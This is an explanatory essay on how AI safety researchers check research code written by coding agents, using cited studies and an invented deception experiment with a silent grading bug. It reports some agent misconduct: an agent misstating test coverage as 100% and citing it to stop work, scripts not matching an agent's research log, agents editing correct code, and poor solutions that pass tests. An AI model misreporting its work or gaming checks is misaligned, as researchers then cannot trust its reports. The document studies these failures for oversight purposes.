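# How AI safety researchers verify research code written by AI agents

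## What agent-written research code is and how it fails

AI safety research studies how AI systems behave and whether that behaviour could do harm. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers ask a model questions, collect hundreds or thousands of answers, score them and compare the scores. Until a few years ago, researchers or their engineers wrote the code for these experiments, but now coding agents often write it. A coding agent is an AI model that writes, runs and revises code by itself in a project's files. Brookings' *The train has left the station*, an essay on coding agents in social science, describes how they execute files, look for errors and possible improvements, and try again, with as much or as little supervision as the user chooses.

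In a safety experiment, the researcher may supply only a paragraph of instructions on which models to compare, which questions to ask, how to score the answers and what to plot. The agent opens the project's files, writes the scripts, tries them on a few questions, fixes whatever crashes and then runs the full experiment. The researcher gets back a plot, a written summary (which may be inaccurate) and a diff, which lists the lines added and removed by a code change. For a new experiment the diff can be long, and many researchers publish without reading all of it. In *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, the blogger zihaoliu describes an odd loop in which an agent that may itself be misaligned or mistaken writes the code for an experiment meant to detect misalignment in another model.

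### From raw answers to a reported number

Researchers call the chain of steps from raw data to reported result a pipeline. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) is a small study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to give way to the user. Its pipeline began with a pool of 300 trivia questions. The code asked a small language model questions, added a scripted objection such as "Are you sure?", and collected a second answer. A judge model, which grades another model's answers, then identified the small model's final answer. More code turned each judgment into a label, counted the labels and computed how often a model gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The two models tested did so 41.8% and 43.1% of the time.

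Each step accepts the previous step's output without checking it, so an error in the middle carries through to the final result. For example, a simpler grader that only searches the response for the text of the right answer would have put the rate of giving way about 18 points lower for one model and 24 points lower for the other. It would pass "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct because the response contains the word "Mars". Both graders run without error and produce a believable percentage.

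### No answer key

Someone who orders a login page knows what it should do and can tell when it does something else. Programmers use the word oracle for any source of right answers that a program's output can be checked against. Product code usually has several, such as a specification, tests and, eventually, user complaints. An experiment has far fewer, because its purpose is to find something the team doesn't already know, such as how often a model deceives people. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) makes the same observation about scientists in general, who often write code to explore data or simulate systems that nobody can observe directly.

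Even product code can fail in ways that only an oracle exposes. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 50 repair tasks from open-source Python projects, with five attempts at each. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every attempt, and 44% of its patches passed the project's tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five patches failed. Those failed patches resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks did, which suggests that GPT-5 was repeating the same misreading rather than making unrelated mistakes. In a further trial, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started, so the correct response was to leave the code alone. All four models still edited the correct code on 60 to 90% of runs.

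These are older models, and newer ones fail less often, but the way Mehta detected the failures is still relevant to research code. Each project came with tests that were independent of the agent, whereas a new experiment has none until somebody writes them. Running the agent again is a poor substitute, because on those 19 tasks a second run would have given the same wrong answer and made it look better supported.

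Errors also accumulate as a project grows. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on agents working through chains of twenty requests drawn from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the chains. Verified agent code was almost as good a base for later work as human code. The failures came from mistakes that the agents didn't notice and then built on. In an experiment, a bad default in a grading script written in the first week might affect every plot in the paper by the third.

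### Loud and silent failures

A script fails loudly when it crashes or returns only some of the numbers it should, so somebody notices and fixes it. A silent failure is an error that lets the code run to the end and return a plausible but wrong result.

The clearest measurement of the difference between agents and chatbots comes from economics. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) gave six models 40 tasks in Stata, R and Python. In one condition, the model was a chatbot that only wrote the script; in another, it was an agent that could run the script, revise it and decide when to stop. The agents got 97% of tasks right, compared with 84% for the chatbots, but cost 3.4 times as much per run. In a version of the paper that covers only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the share rose from 79% to 97%. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones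 (2026) give those same two-model figures in a World Bank blog post, *AI is writing more research code*, and add that every remaining failure was silent. The abstract of the six-model version says that "most" were.

The agents removed almost all of the loud failures because running the script exposes a crash. They removed only about half of the silent ones because a wrong coefficient produces no error message. If nearly all of the agents' 3 percentage points of failures were silent, and that was half of the chatbots' silent failures, then the chatbots' 16 points were roughly 6 silent and 10 loud. On these figures, about 3 in 100 of the agents' completed scripts are wrong, against about 7 in 100 of the chatbots'. An agent's finished script is therefore more trustworthy, but most of the failures that used to alert the researcher are gone.

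An error rate of 3% per task may be tolerable for a single regression, but a pipeline chains many such tasks. If ten steps each had a 3% chance of a silent error, and the errors were independent, about one pipeline in four would contain at least one. Real steps are not independent, and many are easier than an econometric task, so the figure only illustrates how quickly small rates add up. Galiani and colleagues could count silent failures at all because they had the correct values for their 40 tasks.

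Singh and colleagues list some typical silent errors in research code. Merging two tables on an identifier that is not unique can match the wrong records. A command that forcibly drops duplicates keeps whichever record came first. The code computes a different kind of standard error from the one named in the comment above it. In safety work, researchers can mistake such an error for a discovery about the model. zihaoliu imagines an experiment on reward hacking, which is when a model exploits flaws in its scoring to earn points without doing the task. A bug keeps the reward at zero throughout, so the model responds at random, and the researcher concludes that it chose not to cheat.

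### An eight-point effect that is not there

In a hypothetical experiment, a team tests whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) makes a model deceive users more. The team collects 500 answers from the original model (the baseline arm) and 500 from the fine-tuned model. A judge model comments on each answer and ends with a verdict of "deceptive" or "not deceptive". A coding agent wrote the whole pipeline, including a few lines that extract the verdict from the judge's text. Those lines record "not deceptive" when they find no verdict.

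Fine-tuning has not actually changed the deception rate, which is 20% for both models. But the baseline model writes long answers, and a length limit often cuts off the judge's comments on them before the verdict. As a result, 200 of the baseline's 500 grades (40%) are unreadable. Deceptive and honest answers are affected at the same rate, so only 60 of the 100 deceptive answers have a readable verdict. The fine-tuned model writes short answers, and all of its grades are readable.

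| | Baseline | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 500 | 500 |
| Truly deceptive | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Unreadable grades | 200 | 0 |
| Readable verdicts of "deceptive" | 60 | 100 |
| Rate the code reports | 60/500 = 12% | 100/500 = 20% |
| Rate without unreadable grades | 60/300 = 20% | 100/500 = 20% |

The plot shows the fine-tuned model deceiving 8 percentage points more often. The standard error of that difference, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is √(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.20 × 0.80/500), or about 2.3 points. The gap is about three and a half standard errors from zero, and chance would produce one that wide in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. A larger sample would make the false result look more convincing. With 2,000 answers per arm, the gap would stay at 8 points but the standard error would halve, putting the gap about seven standard errors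 from zero.

In general, if a model deceives at rate *p* and the same share *u* of grades is unreadable for deceptive and honest answers, the code reports *p*(1 − *u*). If both arms had lost 40% of their grades, both would show 12%, and the comparison would be correct even though both rates were too low. The bug can also hide a real increase in deception. A fine-tuned model that deceived a third of the time and lost 40% of its grades would show 20%, the same as a baseline that deceived 20% of the time and lost none.

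Dropping the unreadable grades fixes the invented example, since 60 of 300 is 20% and the effect disappears. This works only because grades were unreadable at the same rate for deceptive and honest answers. If the judge had failed on 80 of the 100 deceptive answers, only 20 of the baseline's 300 readable grades would be deceptive, or about 7%, and dropping the unreadable ones would still leave a false gap of about 13 points. Someone has to count the unreadable grades in each arm and find out why they are unreadable.

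Published evaluations also have to choose how to handle judge outputs that the code cannot read. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts a judge label that the code cannot recover as a failure by the model under test. This rule could have distorted the results, but the paper discloses it and reports that it applied to none of the 72,620 graded outputs. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) instead drops unreadable scores, and explains that this is safe because they made up less than 3% of each judge's scores and had a similar mix of causes in the conditions being compared.

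*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that about 18,000 of 193,000 outputs, or 9.7%, received no label because the grading model failed, and that smaller graders failed more often. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that the rate of unreadable judgments depended heavily on the language and the prompt. Some judges also returned validly formatted output with empty fields, which a parser will accept. A team could reproduce the invented bug just by comparing a model's behaviour in English and in another language. The 40% failure rate in one arm of that example is high, though. At 10%, the baseline would show 18%, and with 500 answers per arm, a 2-point gap would be indistinguishable from noise.

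Aamir and Bin Adil describe a similar bug in an appendix to their sycophancy study. Their first graded run of one model returned 190 verdicts of "correct", 10 of "retracted" and none of "incorrect". The code that read the verdicts searched for the word CORRECT first, and INCORRECT contains CORRECT, so it recorded every wrong answer as correct. They caught the bug because a model that small could not have answered every trivia question correctly, and they had read transcripts in which it was plainly wrong. In the invented experiment, the results would not look suspicious, because 12% and 20% are both ordinary rates of deception and the team was looking for a difference between them.

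### How researchers check now

The best evidence on current practice is the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, published in September 2026 and based on responses from July and August 2025. They analysed 527 accounts in which a researcher described one recent programming task, how an AI tool helped with it, and how they decided the output was acceptable. Of the 506 accounts with enough detail to classify, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 22.5% inspecting its output, 19.4% reading the code, about 3% automated tests, and 2% review by another person. Many accounts mentioned more than one check. Two respondents compared the output with a second AI tool's.

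Running the code catches failures that produce an error. This is worth doing with a chatbot's script, because the chatbot never ran it. An agent has already run its script, probably several times, so a researcher who runs it again and sees no error learns very little, and the invented pipeline would also pass this check.

Respondents who reported a particular check, or more checks overall, were not reliably more confident in their evaluation. Those who trusted the tool more, or were more sure they could have done the task well alone, tended to be more confident. Years of programming experience made no clear difference to which checks people reported. One respondent said that the more complicated the code became, "the less I read it".

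These respondents are mostly scientists outside AI safety. About half of the accounts came from the life sciences and engineering, and 8.7% from computer and information sciences. Most respondents named ChatGPT as their main tool and only 1.4% named Claude Code, so the accounts describe pasting in snippets more often than supervising agents. O'Brien and colleagues also counted only what respondents thought worth writing down about a single episode, and they classed a vague "I tested it" as running the code. Safety researchers may well check more, but none of the studies discussed here includes a comparable survey of them. Each researcher also now has more code to check than most of these respondents had, because AI tools have gone from writing snippets to writing whole pipelines.

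### The human baseline

People wrote faulty research code long before agents did. Singh and colleagues cite an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political-science journals that found substantive coding errors in 26 of them. The errors included duplicate observations, wrongly coded treatment variables, and statistical models that differed from the ones described in the text. Yet 85% of the articles were computationally reproducible, meaning that someone else who runs the original code on the original data gets the published numbers. The invented experiment is also reproducible in this sense, because rerunning its grading script on the saved judge outputs gives 12% and 20% every time.

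Not every such error overturns a conclusion, as the labour-economics institute IZA noted in its report on an earlier stage of the same project. The rate of 26 in 110 is also not settled. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an AI workflow over 4,452 published replication packages, the bundles of data and code that accompany economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be as small as a number that does not match its table, so this count supplements the audit's but does not replace it.

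It is harder to say whether agents do better or worse than people. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an article in *The Economist* about 1,000 economics papers written by AI agents. An AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of them. In a separate check, several AI models and a human reviewer examined 100 papers accepted by the top five economics journals and found a grave error in one in ten. The two checks used different checkers and standards, and *The Economist* warns against comparing them directly. Both also counted errors of every kind, not only coding errors. The figures don't suggest that agent-written work needs less checking than human work, but they also don't establish how much more it needs.

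Outsiders also often lack the information they need to reproduce an agent's runs, even when its code is public. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of a research project. Of these, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released random seeds or execution records.

Researchers check agent-written code in five main ways, and they disagree about which deserves the most effort. Some think nothing can replace reading the diff and the raw outputs that the code processed. Others check the code's behaviour with tests and invariants (statements that must hold whatever the result turns out to be, such as "every sampled answer has exactly one grade") that the agent had no part in writing. A third group prefers known-answer checks, in which they run the pipeline on data whose correct result they established beforehand,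 sometimes with an effect of known size planted in it. A fourth group trusts none of these methods for the most important parts of the code, so they rewrite those parts by hand and compare the two versions. The last group asks another AI model to find faults in the code.

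## Reading the changes and the raw outputs

Some researchers insist on reading agent-written code because no specification covers every case, and people discover many cases only while they build the experiment. In the invented deception experiment, nobody had thought of judge comments without a verdict, so the team's instructions didn't cover them and the agent decided how to grade them. Even if the team had written a rule for missing verdicts, the agent would still have had to decide how to handle refusals, duplicate questions and requests that time out. A researcher who never opens the code doesn't learn which unplanned cases the agent ran into or how it handled them.

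Deciding whether code matches a specification also takes judgement. Several different programs could fit the instruction "grade each answer for deception" and produce different rates of deception, and only someone who knows what the experiment is for can tell which program the team meant. Experiments on language models have no equivalent of the automatic checker that accepts or rejects entries in a programming contest, or of Lean, a language that lets mathematicians have a computer check every step of a proof.

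Defenders of reading add that few other checks are independent of the agent. An agent that misreads the instructions can repeat the mistake in its code, tests, documentation and summary. A person who understands the code can compare it with their own idea of the experiment. Routine reading also corrects for researchers' tendency to search much harder for bugs when a result disappoints them than when it is the one they hoped for. A team that expected fine-tuning to increase deception, for example, would be less likely to look for a bug behind an eight-point rise.

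Defenders of this position accept that understanding the code doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour from the source code of an experiment. They would also concentrate on the most important code rather than give every line equal attention. But they think a result deserves little weight if nobody understands the code that produced it, especially when the result might help justify releasing a dangerous model.

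### The case for reading less

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes automating software work in stages. In the later stages, people stop reviewing the code. When the agent gets something wrong, they ask what context it lacked and add that to its instructions or specification. Cherny says Anthropic is at the third stage and moving towards the fourth, which he has reached in his own work. The approach depends on giving the agent ways to check its work from end to end, on automated review, and on sandboxing, which means running the agent where it can do little damage. Cherny advises teams to make sure these safeguards are trustworthy before they move up a stage.

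*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) gives a fuller account of the practice. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code. Engineers submit it as pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before merging them into the shared code. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh session. More automated checks follow, and a classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. The team thinks asking whether a human read the code is an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check should catch it. From June to September 2026, the team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, and the share it later had to revert fell by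 more than 40%.

These are good results for a product, although if the volume had doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverted changes would still have risen by a fifth. They are weaker evidence about research, because people revert a change when they notice that it broke something. Claude Code's developers release changes gradually and watch for problems, but the wrong plot in the deception experiment breaks nothing, so a team that tracked reverts would not detect it. Later experiments might expose the error, but researchers disagree about how often that happens.

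Osmani, Lunt and Wang add that code review is also meant to spread an understanding of the code across the team. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the Claude Code team accepts that nobody has a complete mental model of its codebase. One of the team's pull requests went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Product engineers may be able to accept this, because they can watch how the product behaves. Researchers have to explain how they got their number and what else could have produced it. If they don't know how their code treats a missing verdict, they can't defend the eight points.

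The two camps disagree less than they first appear to. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* has Claude review code for style, bugs and tests, while people review the parts where domain expertise matters. In an experiment, that expertise matters most in the grading and the statistics, so a research team that followed this rule would still read them. The hard part is recognising which changes affect them, because a small fix to a grading script can look like routine maintenance.

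The best argument against reading everything is that there is too much to read. Anthropic's main code repository went from about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produced. Most safety teams are far smaller than Anthropic, but each researcher can run several agents at once. A researcher who reads 300 lines an hour, for example, would need ten hours to read a 3,000-line pipeline, and the agent might rewrite half of it the next day.

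### Reviewing a diff

Small changes are easier to review. A researcher can have the agent write only the grader, then review it before the agent starts on the statistics. It also helps to separate tidying, such as renaming variables or moving functions, from changes that could alter a number. Most people can check a 40-line diff in which five lines affect the grades, but they probably won't read those five lines in a 2,000-line diff.

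Agents tend to make larger changes than people do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied one company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The median AI-written pull request there changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. When reviewing AI-written changes, the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) put more weight on the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the agent than on the usual cues about authorship.

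When a diff is too long to read with equal care, it makes sense to start with the code where a mistake would change the result without stopping the run. Errors in progress bars, command-line options and plot colours are usually visible or harmless, so that code can be read later.

| Part of the code | What to ask | Example of a silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Does the number of rows match the source file? | The loader skips every line it cannot parse |
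| Joins | Is the identifier unique in both tables? | Some answers get another question's answer key |
| Prompt templates | What text did the model actually receive? | Only one arm gets the system prompt |
| Label mapping | Does 1 mean the same thing in every file? | Two labels swap and the effect changes sign |
| Exception handling | What does the code record when a step fails? | A failed request becomes an ordinary grade |
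| Metric | Which cases are in the denominator? | Refusals count in one arm but not in the other |

The bug in the deception experiment falls under exception handling. Suppose the agent's first version of the grading script crashed partway through a run. The agent traced the crash to a judge comment with no verdict and made the following change, which it described as "Fix crash on missing verdict".

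```diff
 def read_verdict(comment):
     match = re.search(r"VERDICT: (not deceptive|deceptive)", comment)
+    if match is None:
+        return "not deceptive"
     return match.group(1)
```

The plus signs mark the added lines. The function searches the judge's comment for the word "VERDICT" followed by one of the two labels, and returns the label. In the old version, a comment without a verdict stopped the run with an error. The new version records "not deceptive" and continues. The agent's description is accurate and the crash is gone, but nothing now alerts the researcher when a verdict is missing.

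A reader can spot this by checking where each returned value comes from. The second added line returns a grade that the judge never gave, while the last line returns something the judge wrote. The same check is useful wherever code fills a gap with an ordinary-looking value, such as an error handler that returns zero or a command that replaces missing entries with the average. A safer version would return a separate label, such as "unreadable", and the script would report how many answers in each arm received it.

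The diff doesn't show how often the new lines run. The length limit that cuts off the judge's comments is in a settings file this change doesn't touch, and nothing in the function suggests that it affects one arm more than the other. A reviewer who assumed that missing verdicts were rare might reasonably approve the change. Somebody has to count the missing verdicts or look at the outputs to find out that they make up 40% of one arm.

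### A single file for the headline result

After several weeks of changes, even someone who read every diff may have lost track of how the parts fit together. Some researchers then ask the agent for a single-file reproduction, a short script that computes the main result without calling the rest of the project's code. They read the script from top to bottom, run it, and check whether the main effect has the same direction and roughly the same size as in the original. This is much less work than reading the whole project, and a colleague who has never seen it can do the check too.

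The script's starting point determines which errors it can expose. If it starts from the saved grades of the deception experiment, it will report 12% and 20% again, because the bug affected the grades before the code saved them. If it starts from the judge's comments, it has to handle missing verdicts, and in a 50-line file a reader will find the line that does this within minutes.

Running the script without reading it gives much weaker evidence, because the same agent may carry the same default into the new file, and both versions will then produce the same wrong answer. Writing the second version by hand, without looking at the first, gives a researcher a more independent check but takes more work.

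### Reading raw inputs, outputs and grades

To check the outputs, a researcher draws a random sample of cases and, for each one, puts the prompt, the model's answer, the judge's full comment and the grade that the code recorded side by side. The prompt should be the filled-in text that the model received, not the template, because a template can look right while the code fills it with the wrong question. In the deception experiment, this layout makes the bug obvious, because the judge's comment breaks off mid-sentence next to a grade of "not deceptive".

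Because 40% of the baseline cases look like this, a small sample is enough. Ten random baseline cases would include none of them only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). The check is much weaker if the researcher sees the answers and grades without the judge's comments. The only visible errors are then the 40 deceptive answers that the code graded as honest, which are 8% of the baseline arm. Even a reader who judged every answer perfectly would find none of these errors 43% of the time in a sample of ten, and 19% of the time in a sample of twenty.

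Choosing the most interesting cases would be worse. Researchers often read the answers marked "deceptive" because those are striking and can serve as examples in the paper. In the invented experiment, every answer with that grade really is deceptive, so reading only those would reveal none of the errors. The errors are all among the 440 baseline answers graded "not deceptive", and 200 of those answers have no verdict. Drawing a separate random sample for each arm and each grade avoids this problem.

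If a fault affects a share *f* of cases, a random sample of *n* misses it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected case, the researcher needs about 3/*f* cases, which is 30 for a fault that affects one in ten and 300 for a fault that affects one in a hundred. Sampling is therefore poor at finding rare faults. A fault that changes 1% of the grades can move the overall rate by at most 1 percentage point, but that could be a large error in a study of rare behaviour, where the true rate may itself be around 1%.

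Some bugs don't show up in individual outputs. A reader could go through all 1,000 answers and find nothing wrong even though the code computes the wrong standard error or leaves refusals out of one denominator. These bugs are easier to find in the diff. Reading outputs works better for faults that depend on what the models produced, such as the cut-off comments, and it helped Aamir and Bin Adil catch the bug in their sycophancy grader.

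### The Inspect Evals rules

Inspect Evals is a public collection of AI evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute hosts and outside contributors help maintain. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* encourages people to use coding agents, but requires a person to review and test all production code from a model before submitting it. An agent may open a pull request only as a draft. The contributor reviews the draft and then marks it as ready, which brings in the project's reviewers. A language model does an initial automated review.

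Contributors must also write their own replies to comments from people, because the maintainers say they don't want to converse with an unlabelled AI. An agent may write the first description of the change and answer comments that carry an AI label. The rule probably also encourages contributors to gain some understanding of the code, since they have to answer questions about it themselves. The guide leaves contributors responsible for fixing the problems that reviewers raise and warns that reviewers can't find every problem.

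The project asks contributors to check outputs as well as code by running the changed evaluation from end to end on a few samples (the guide's example uses ten) and analysing the transcripts where relevant. If a change could affect results, they also raise the evaluation's version number, so that nobody unknowingly compares scores from two different graders. In the project's agent workflows, the agent keeps a file of things it was unsure about, so a human reader knows where to look first. In the deception experiment, an entry such as "missing verdicts count as not deceptive" would have directed the reader to the bug. But an agent that thinks it is fixing a crash may not regard that choice as uncertain, and so may not record it.

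For a complete new evaluation, Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* calls for three documents. The first summarises the quality of the code. The second assesses validity, meaning whether the evaluation's name fits what it measures and whether the dataset and scoring are sound. The third analyses transcripts from each model, which contributors may limit to a random sample of 100. By the formula above, a sample of that size has about a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 3% of cases. Agents can draft all three documents, and the project encourages people to spot-check and correct them. A human maintainer then reviews the code.

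Inspect Evals has since stopped accepting code for new evaluations, and authors now add finished ones to a register. The project now recommends the checklist for self-review instead of enforcing it. A person must still review agent-written code in bug fixes and updates. The people who wrote the checklist call it too heavy for most pull requests, and a team running a two-day exploratory experiment would probably agree. Any team can adopt the draft rule, which takes almost no effort.

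### How well people review AI-written code

Software engineers have studied code inspection since the 1970s, but the older studies looked at people reading other people's code, usually in much smaller quantities. Studies from 2026 cover people reviewing AI-written changes, though nearly all concern software products. Most measure comments, approvals and delays, whereas a research team would rather know how many result-changing bugs a careful reader misses.

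Some evidence suggests that reviewers look less closely at agents' code as they get used to it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their inline comments fell by 22%. The typical change had not become smaller, so size doesn't explain the shift. Approval rates for human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers had not just become more lenient in general. But they may have learned, correctly, that certain routine changes from an agent are safe, which would also produce more approvals and fewer comments.

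The comment rate has also dropped for code with no sign of AI involvement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on pull requests without detectable AI use. The second group probably includes some AI-written code, because the detection methods miss some of it. Longer pull requests would also lower the rate, even if reviewers wrote as many comments on each one as before.

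The company study suggests the opposite. After the mandate, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Yet AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who similarly found, across 278,790 review conversations, that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-written code than on human-written code.

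Organisations seem able to keep up human review, at least for a while, when they make it part of the job. Late in the period, though, the company began to send changes through AI review and automatic approval. A safety team of three has no pool of reviewers to expand, and often the only reviewer is the researcher who wants the result.

More comments also don't necessarily mean more of the right comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes Haider and Zimmermann's analysis of 19,450 comments on agent-written pull requests. Besides correctness, reviewers often raised documentation, code style, refactoring, testing and security. Most of these can wait in a research project. A reviewer could leave a dozen sensible comments on the deception pipeline without asking how it handles a missing verdict.

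Code review was often cursory even before the latest agents. Anthropic reports in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments before it introduced an AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. Some of the pull requests without such comments presumably needed none, so the increase doesn't show how many bugs people had missed.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who were given an AI-written review found more minor issues but did not find more of the serious ones. They saved no time and were no more confident in their conclusions. The AI reviews had shifted their attention towards the issues the reviews listed, which is a reason to read the grading and the statistics before opening an AI reviewer's comments.

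Reading an agent's work is hardest for people who don't know the subject. One researcher let an agent run a small interpretability project (a study of how a model works internally) for about 36 hours, then couldn't bring themselves to write it up. Most of the code they inspected had no obvious mistakes, but the scripts sometimes didn't do quite what the agent's research log described. Parts of the code looked suspicious, but the researcher didn't know the field well enough to be confident of catching every error. This is a single case with an older model, but the problem is likely to spread because agents make it easy to run experiments in unfamiliar fields.

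*Plausible Is Not Enough* surveyed practitioners, who said they valued their own independent reasoning above tests or explanations before approving an AI-written change. They also said they were more likely to withhold approval from such a change if they remained unsure. These answers are self-reported, however, and the reviewers in *Habituation at the Gate* approved more as time went on.

### Steering instead of reading

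Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, offers a different remedy in *Read Less, Steer More*. Junior programmers had asked Yang how to get better at reading code, because their agents produced so much of it. Yang thinks anyone who treats an agent's output as code to read has already gone wrong, and advises programmers to control the agent more tightly while it works, make it justify whatever looks odd and have it write the code the way they want. In Yang's view, the agent then acts as a very fast typist, and people rarely struggle to read code they have effectively just written.

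Yang agrees in part with those who favor reading the code. The advice is for people who want to understand the code line by line, and Yang warns them against "vibe coding", in which the user lets the agent work and hardly looks at the code. Yang suggests that beginners spend some time with automatic acceptance off and read every edit as it arrives, but thinks experienced users do better with it on. Yang also thinks that people who work out their ideas by typing code should keep doing so, at least at first, and that discovering something new about a problem still has to happen at human speed.

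Much of safety research is work of that last kind. Steering lets a researcher impose decisions they have already thought about, such as which judge to use or how to word the question. Nobody on the team had foreseen the missing verdicts, so nobody could have instructed the agent about them. They first came up when the script crashed, and a researcher reading each edit at that point would have had only two new lines to check.

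## Tests and invariants written independently of the agent

Researchers who don't have time to read a pipeline can still test how it behaves. A test is a short program that runs part of the code on a chosen input and reports a failure if the output differs from what the test's author expected. A computer can rerun the test after every change, however many lines the agent rewrote, so supporters of testing expect it to keep up with agents better than reading the code does.

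In *Vibe Coding* (2025), the interpretability researcher David Bau describes using Claude Code to expand a fractal-drawing web page from 780 lines to more than 13,600. Bau stopped reading the code in detail. At first the agent came back every few minutes with something that didn't work, which Bau had to test by hand. Bau's first rule is therefore to automate the tests, which let the agent find its own mistakes and work for about half an hour at a time. But the tests had gaps, and the agent produced poor solutions that passed them. The second rule is to test the tests, for instance by feeding the program random inputs or measuring which lines the tests run. This also needed supervision, because the agent's first measurement wrongly reported that the tests covered 100% of the lines, and the agent kept citing that figure as a reason to stop working on coverage. Good tests eventually let Bau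 go back to reading the code, because they showed which small part of it deserved a person's attention.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu makes the stronger claim that a workflow with heavy testing and no routine code review produced much higher quality than any review-based workflow he has seen or heard of. He saw it at Centaur, a chip company he left in 2013. About 20 designers worked with 20 test engineers, and roughly 1,000 machines ran tests, most of them newly generated, around the clock. Fewer than one significant bug a year reached users. Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort.

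This is one person's account of one company, where people rather than agents wrote the code. A processor also has a detailed specification of what each instruction should do, which an experiment lacks. Luu has heard many such objections and says the method has since worked on every kind of software people told him it couldn't handle. But he doesn't think agents can use it on their own. The people he has talked to who care about quality rate the tests models write by default between worthless and marginally useful.

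### When the tests share the mistake

An agent that misreads a task can repeat the mistake in its tests. In the deception experiment, the agent made its grading function return "not deceptive" when the judge's comment has no verdict. If the team then asks for tests, the agent may write one that expects "not deceptive" for a comment without a verdict. That test would pass despite the bug and fail if someone fixed it.

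Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often models write tests that treat a bug as correct behaviour. They asked 11 models from 2025 to write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs, then ran every test on both the buggy and the corrected code. When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests passed on it and failed on the corrected version, while 2.98% did the reverse and exposed the bug. When the models saw the corrected code instead, the figures were 0.46% and 8.51%. The models that wrote the most useful tests from corrected code also wrote the most tests that accepted the bug when they saw buggy code, so a more capable model won't necessarily avoid the problem.

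Models found bugs in more methods when they wrote tests without the buggy code in view. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had each model describe what a method was meant to do, then write tests from that description alone. This raised the average number of methods with at least one bug-finding test from about 45 to 73. The average was only 52 when the buggy code stayed in view alongside the description, and 55 when models saw only the code around the method, with no description.

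Models seem to be much better at choosing test inputs than at stating the right output. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 faults in code by five models and had models write the tests too. They counted a fault as triggered if a test ran an input on which the faulty program gave the wrong output, and as detected if the test also rejected that output. Test suites triggered 32 to 39% of the faults, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, but detected only 1 to 2%, so they accepted the wrong output for more than nine in ten of the faults they triggered. These rates don't apply to ordinary bugs, because the researchers deliberately kept the hardest fault for each task and found that most faults in model-written code are easy to catch. Writing the expected outputs from the task description,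 with the code hidden, improved detection by only around 6.6% on average.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports more favourable results. Model-written tests caught 20 of 29 real Python bugs (69%) when the model received relevant retrieved material, while the existing human-written tests caught 5 (17.2%). The comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because bugs in a project's history have usually got past the project's own tests. Still, it shows that model-written tests can find real bugs, and a research team can use them if it controls what the model sees while writing them.

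Agents also tend to test with mocks, which are fake components that replace real ones during a test, such as a pretend judge that instantly returns a fixed comment. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' test commits (saved sets of changes) added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Mocks are often fine, and they make tests fast and cheap to run. But a mock judge that always finishes its comment would let every test of the deception pipeline pass, even though the real judge's comments broke off in 40% of the baseline cases.

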